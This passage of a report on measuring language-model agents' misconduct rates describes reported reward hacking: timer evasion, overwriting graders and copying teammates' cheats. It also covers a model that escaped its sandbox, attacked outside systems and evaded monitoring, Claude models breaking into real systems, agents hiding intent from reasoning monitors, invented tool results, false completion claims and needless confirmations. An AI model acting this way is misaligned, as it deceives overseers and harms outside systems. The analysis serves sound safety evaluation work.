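A test of how a robot performs after the human leaves should also run without task resets if the robot will have to work without them. Luo and colleagues used scripts or people to set up each of their 100 trials. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm at first succeeded when it ran the cube task alone, but then failed all five attempts once each began where the last had ended. All its demonstrations had started from one home position, and the failures stopped when the arm returned there between attempts.

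## Language-model agents: misconduct rates during training and in use

A force sensor can detect a robot arm pressing too hard on a motherboard, but no comparable sensor can detect misconduct by an AI agent that writes software, and some of the agent's worst behaviour receives a perfect score.

A language-model agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files as well as write text. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. In a typical episode, the agent reads a description of a bug, submits a fix, and earns a reward if the code passes a set of tests. Each training update makes the agent more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful attempts.

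Developers count several kinds of behaviour as unsafe. An agent may run a destructive command, such as one that deletes somebody's data, or deceive the user, such as by reporting unfinished work as done. It may also cheat on the tests, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The web page *Reward Hacking* describes a case in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had to make a training program run faster. The model moved the computation into a function that the timer didn't cover, so the measured time fell although the program was no faster.

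Nobody can calculate the hidden performance function for a large piece of software the way Leike and colleagues could for a gridworld. Instead, a judge, often another language model, has to read the agent's work and decide what counts as misconduct.

### Hacking curves

The experiment in *Steering RL Training* (2025) used a small model, Qwen3-4B, which solved programming puzzles but could also overwrite the function that marked its answers. In every observed run, it found this loophole after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. It then cheated 79% of the time in the evaluation environment.

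A developer who stopped at step 70 would probably have seen a flat curve near zero. An average over the whole run would also be misleading, as it was in Road Runner.

*Steering RL Training* also reports attempts to overwrite the marking function separately from successful cheating. By late in training, the model tampered with the function in nearly all cases, even when its answer was correct. Like the attempted catastrophes in Pong, these attempts show a habit that a count of successes would miss.

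A flat curve might hide a small but growing tendency to cheat. EleutherAI, a research group, has studied whether the reweighting method that Uesato and colleagues used for rare falls can estimate very low hacking rates. If a model cheats once in a billion attempts and a training run contains a million attempts, the chance of any cheating during the run is about 0.1%, provided the rate doesn't rise. But a model can write the same cheat in a huge number of ways, so a search for cheats can easily miss the versions the model would actually write.

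Hacking rates also depend on the tasks used to measure them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable tests. They measured hacking on new programming puzzles whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that the model could pass only by cheating. Its hacking rate on these puzzles rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. The rate rose only slightly on similar tasks from real software projects and on written tasks with an exploitable marking scheme.

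Some models had also been trained to follow a written constitution that forbade gaming an evaluation. These models still learned to cheat on code, but cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on the written tasks. A developer who tested only on the written tasks would have concluded that the constitution was working.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), another coding model's rate rose from 4% to 41% after fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning. The 41% isn't directly comparable to the 38% because the denominators differ. *Countdown-Code* describes its rates as shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests. If 50 of 100 solutions pass and 20 of those are cheats, the rate is 40% of passing solutions but 20% of all solutions.

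### How the judge's errors enter the curve

A judge's flags include false alarms, as a shield's blocks do, and these matter most when misconduct is rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 35 of every 100,000 turns, and the judge catches all of these but also wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent turns. It will flag about 135 turns, of which 100 are innocent. The same false-alarm rate would add less than 0.1 percentage points to a hacking rate of 38%.

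Missed cases are more misleading if the share of hacks the judge misses changes during training. If the true hacking rate doubles from 20% to 40% while the share the judge catches halves from 90% to 45%, the flagged rate stays at 18%. A similar effect can occur when the judge's verdict is part of the reward. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Even without that pressure, Khursheed and colleagues found that monitors caught a smaller share of hacks by the models trained on a constitution than of hacks by gpt-oss-20b. A lower flagged rate for those models would therefore be weak evidence that they cheat less.

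Researchers can measure a judge's errors by checking a sample of its verdicts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used a program to flag cheating, then had language models read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. In the first experiment, 78% of the flags were correct. After Vaid revised the program, at least 99.4% were correct in the next six experiments. The 10% sample is needed to estimate how much cheating the program missed. For example, three cheats in the sample would imply about 30 among all the unflagged submissions. But the language models may share the blind spots of the model they are checking. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about evaluators from the same model family.

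The tests can also be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and found that the tests for 14 of them accepted an incorrect solution. Among tasks of similar difficulty, models scored about 14 percentage points higher on those with weak tests. The higher scores don't show deliberate cheating, since an unintentional error can also pass a weak test.

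*EvilGenie* (2025) identified nine ambiguous problems among its 154, including some whose tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem's description. If an agent writes code to fit such a test, two careful judges could disagree about whether it cheated.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Cheating on a programming puzzle does little harm by itself, but it is more serious if an agent that learns to cheat also starts to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. In a later experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable.

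The model learned to cheat in training. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to get the answers. It would tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The version of the model from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

However, the trained model looked normal in tests that had no visible grader and no reward for misconduct. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model refused harmful requests from ordinary users, but might comply if the prompt said its answer would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Qi and colleagues concluded that standard behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

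Like the diabetes agents, this model was less safe under some conditions than others, and averaging over a mixed test would hide the difference. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of tasks with a visible grader and never otherwise. If 50 of the 1,000 tasks in a safety test have a visible grader, the measured misconduct rate is 2%. In a coding service where 80% of tasks have one, such as a set of visible tests, the rate would be 32%. Reporting separate rates for tasks with and without a visible grader would prevent this underestimate.

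The experiment used an extreme amount of bad training. Anthropic's ordinary training also contains faulty tasks, but in a smaller proportion. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's problems. The Japanese technology site @IT reported that a review that began in April 2026 found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of Anthropic's production training environments. Two months earlier, the company had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after signs of reward hacking. A learning curve that resumes from the restored version omits those three days, which are the best record of how the hacking began.

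### Forecasts and rates after release

The most direct way to check a safety test is to compare its result with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a language-model judge checked it for 20 kinds of misconduct, refined from the categories in a December 2025 post on the same approach.

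The table shows five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presents as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
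| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that invented tool results would become about three times as common. It predicted that the rates in the last two rows would fall, but both rose. Its prediction for the last row was too low by a factor of 21.

Forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them. Tests built from prompts that had caused problems before did so for seven. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change was about as accurate as the simulation across all 20 categories. The researchers finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results.

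Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, not from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had copied the live system perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For many categories, the rate in use varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during those weeks.

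One reason to test on real conversations is that models can recognise artificial tests and might behave better in them than in use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a record came from a test, it answered yes for at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional test, but for only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Rates per reply also look smaller than rates per conversation. At 35.2 per 100,000 replies, if each reply carries the same independent risk, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 1.7% chance of containing the browser trick. Even a large sample will probably miss very rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one.

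Their main results cover chat and exclude the company's coding agent, business customers and conversations with attached files. Agents are harder to simulate because their commands change files and other systems. In a separate test on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, another model simulated the result of each command. A third model, shown pairs of real and simulated sessions, did no better than chance at picking the real one when the simulating model had access to the original files and other records. This is good evidence that the simulated sessions looked realistic, but it doesn't establish that the misconduct rates were accurate.

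### Four incidents and their denominators

Serious misconduct may occur only a few times, so its measured rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

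Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000 transcripts. The fourth incident was in transcripts that this search missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no other incidents as serious. Counting all four incidents, the rate in this larger set was one per 120 million transcripts.

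Neither figure estimates the risk in the situation that caused the incidents, an exercise with real internet access and conflicting signs about whether it was a simulation. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates are also uncertain because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

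Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe. None of them had combined mixed evidence about whether the model was in a simulation with a task that had no permitted solution. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

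Training data also gave little warning of the incidents. One of the main faults in the incidents was that models misread evidence in ways that justified continuing the task. Anthropic checked how often this happened during training and found that it did occur, but the rate did not rise. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the training tasks don't directly reward the fault. The rate could also have stayed flat because the fault was present at the start and training failed to remove it.

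System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, now cover several stages separately. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has separate sections for Anthropic's findings from training, reward-hacking tests and pilot use. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", which Anthropic attributes to greater uncertainty after the incidents. A reader can't convert this label into a rate or test it against later events.

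According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of internal sessions with its own coding agents, and each of the most common kinds of misconduct affected less than 1% of traffic. In 10 million sessions, a rate just under 1% would still be nearly 100,000 cases.

Comparisons between models should report the number of different situations tested as well as the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One attempt per scenario, scored yes or no, could only produce multiples of 4%, so the 0.8% is probably an average over repeated attempts. Repeating attempts makes the rates more precise for those 25 scenarios but adds no evidence about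 other scenarios.

### Agents that see each other's work

Most of these evaluations examine one agent at a time, but many agents now work in teams. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how much this matters. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, along with instructions not to write code just to satisfy the tests. It could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

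In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the teammate, because the team instructions also explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Adding that sentence alone raised the cheating rate among single agents from 7% to 44% (30 of 68). When only the number of accepted cheats in the record changed, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

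A low rate for single agents can therefore turn into a high rate for a team. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating in the first round, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.93^{16} \approx 0.69 .$$

If every cheat is then accepted and seen by the whole team, and agents respond at the rates of 94% and 4%, about 66% of agents will cheat in the second round. The true figure could be lower because agents built on the same model tend to cheat on the same problems, so fewer teams would start with a cheat.

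Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Counting only accepted cheats would have made this team look almost perfectly safe.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its true rate of failing to report in that setting could be as high as about 3.5%. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

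Agents that influence one another are also not independent observations. In 12 networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. An error range for the overall rate should therefore treat each network as one observation, which gives 12 observations instead of thousands. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule, which suggests that the problem matters as much as how an agent's neighbours behave. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

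### Measures that carry over from robotics

The distinction between attempted and completed harm and the comparison of training with later use both apply directly to language-model agents. Cumulative counts and cost rates also work, but only while the judge and its definition of misconduct stay the same. If a developer improves the judge halfway through training, the curve will jump even if the agent hasn't changed. Rescoring a sample of old transcripts with the new judge would show how much of the jump comes from the judge.

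A cost limit is harder to transfer to language-model agents. Safety Gym's limit of 25 works because every task uses the same simple cost signal. There is no agreed way to weigh a needless request for confirmation against a deleted database, so a limit on their total would mean little. Separate limits for each kind of misconduct make more sense, with the severity of each event recorded next to the count. The longest run of unsafe steps is also a poor measure, since an agent can delete a database with a single command.

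Freezing the policy gives less assurance for a language-model agent than for a robot in a fixed workplace. Vaid's agents all used models with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts), yet one accepted cheat in a shared file changed what most of them did. A report of a language-model agent's misconduct rate should therefore describe the model version, the agent's instructions and tools, and the other agents' work that it could see.
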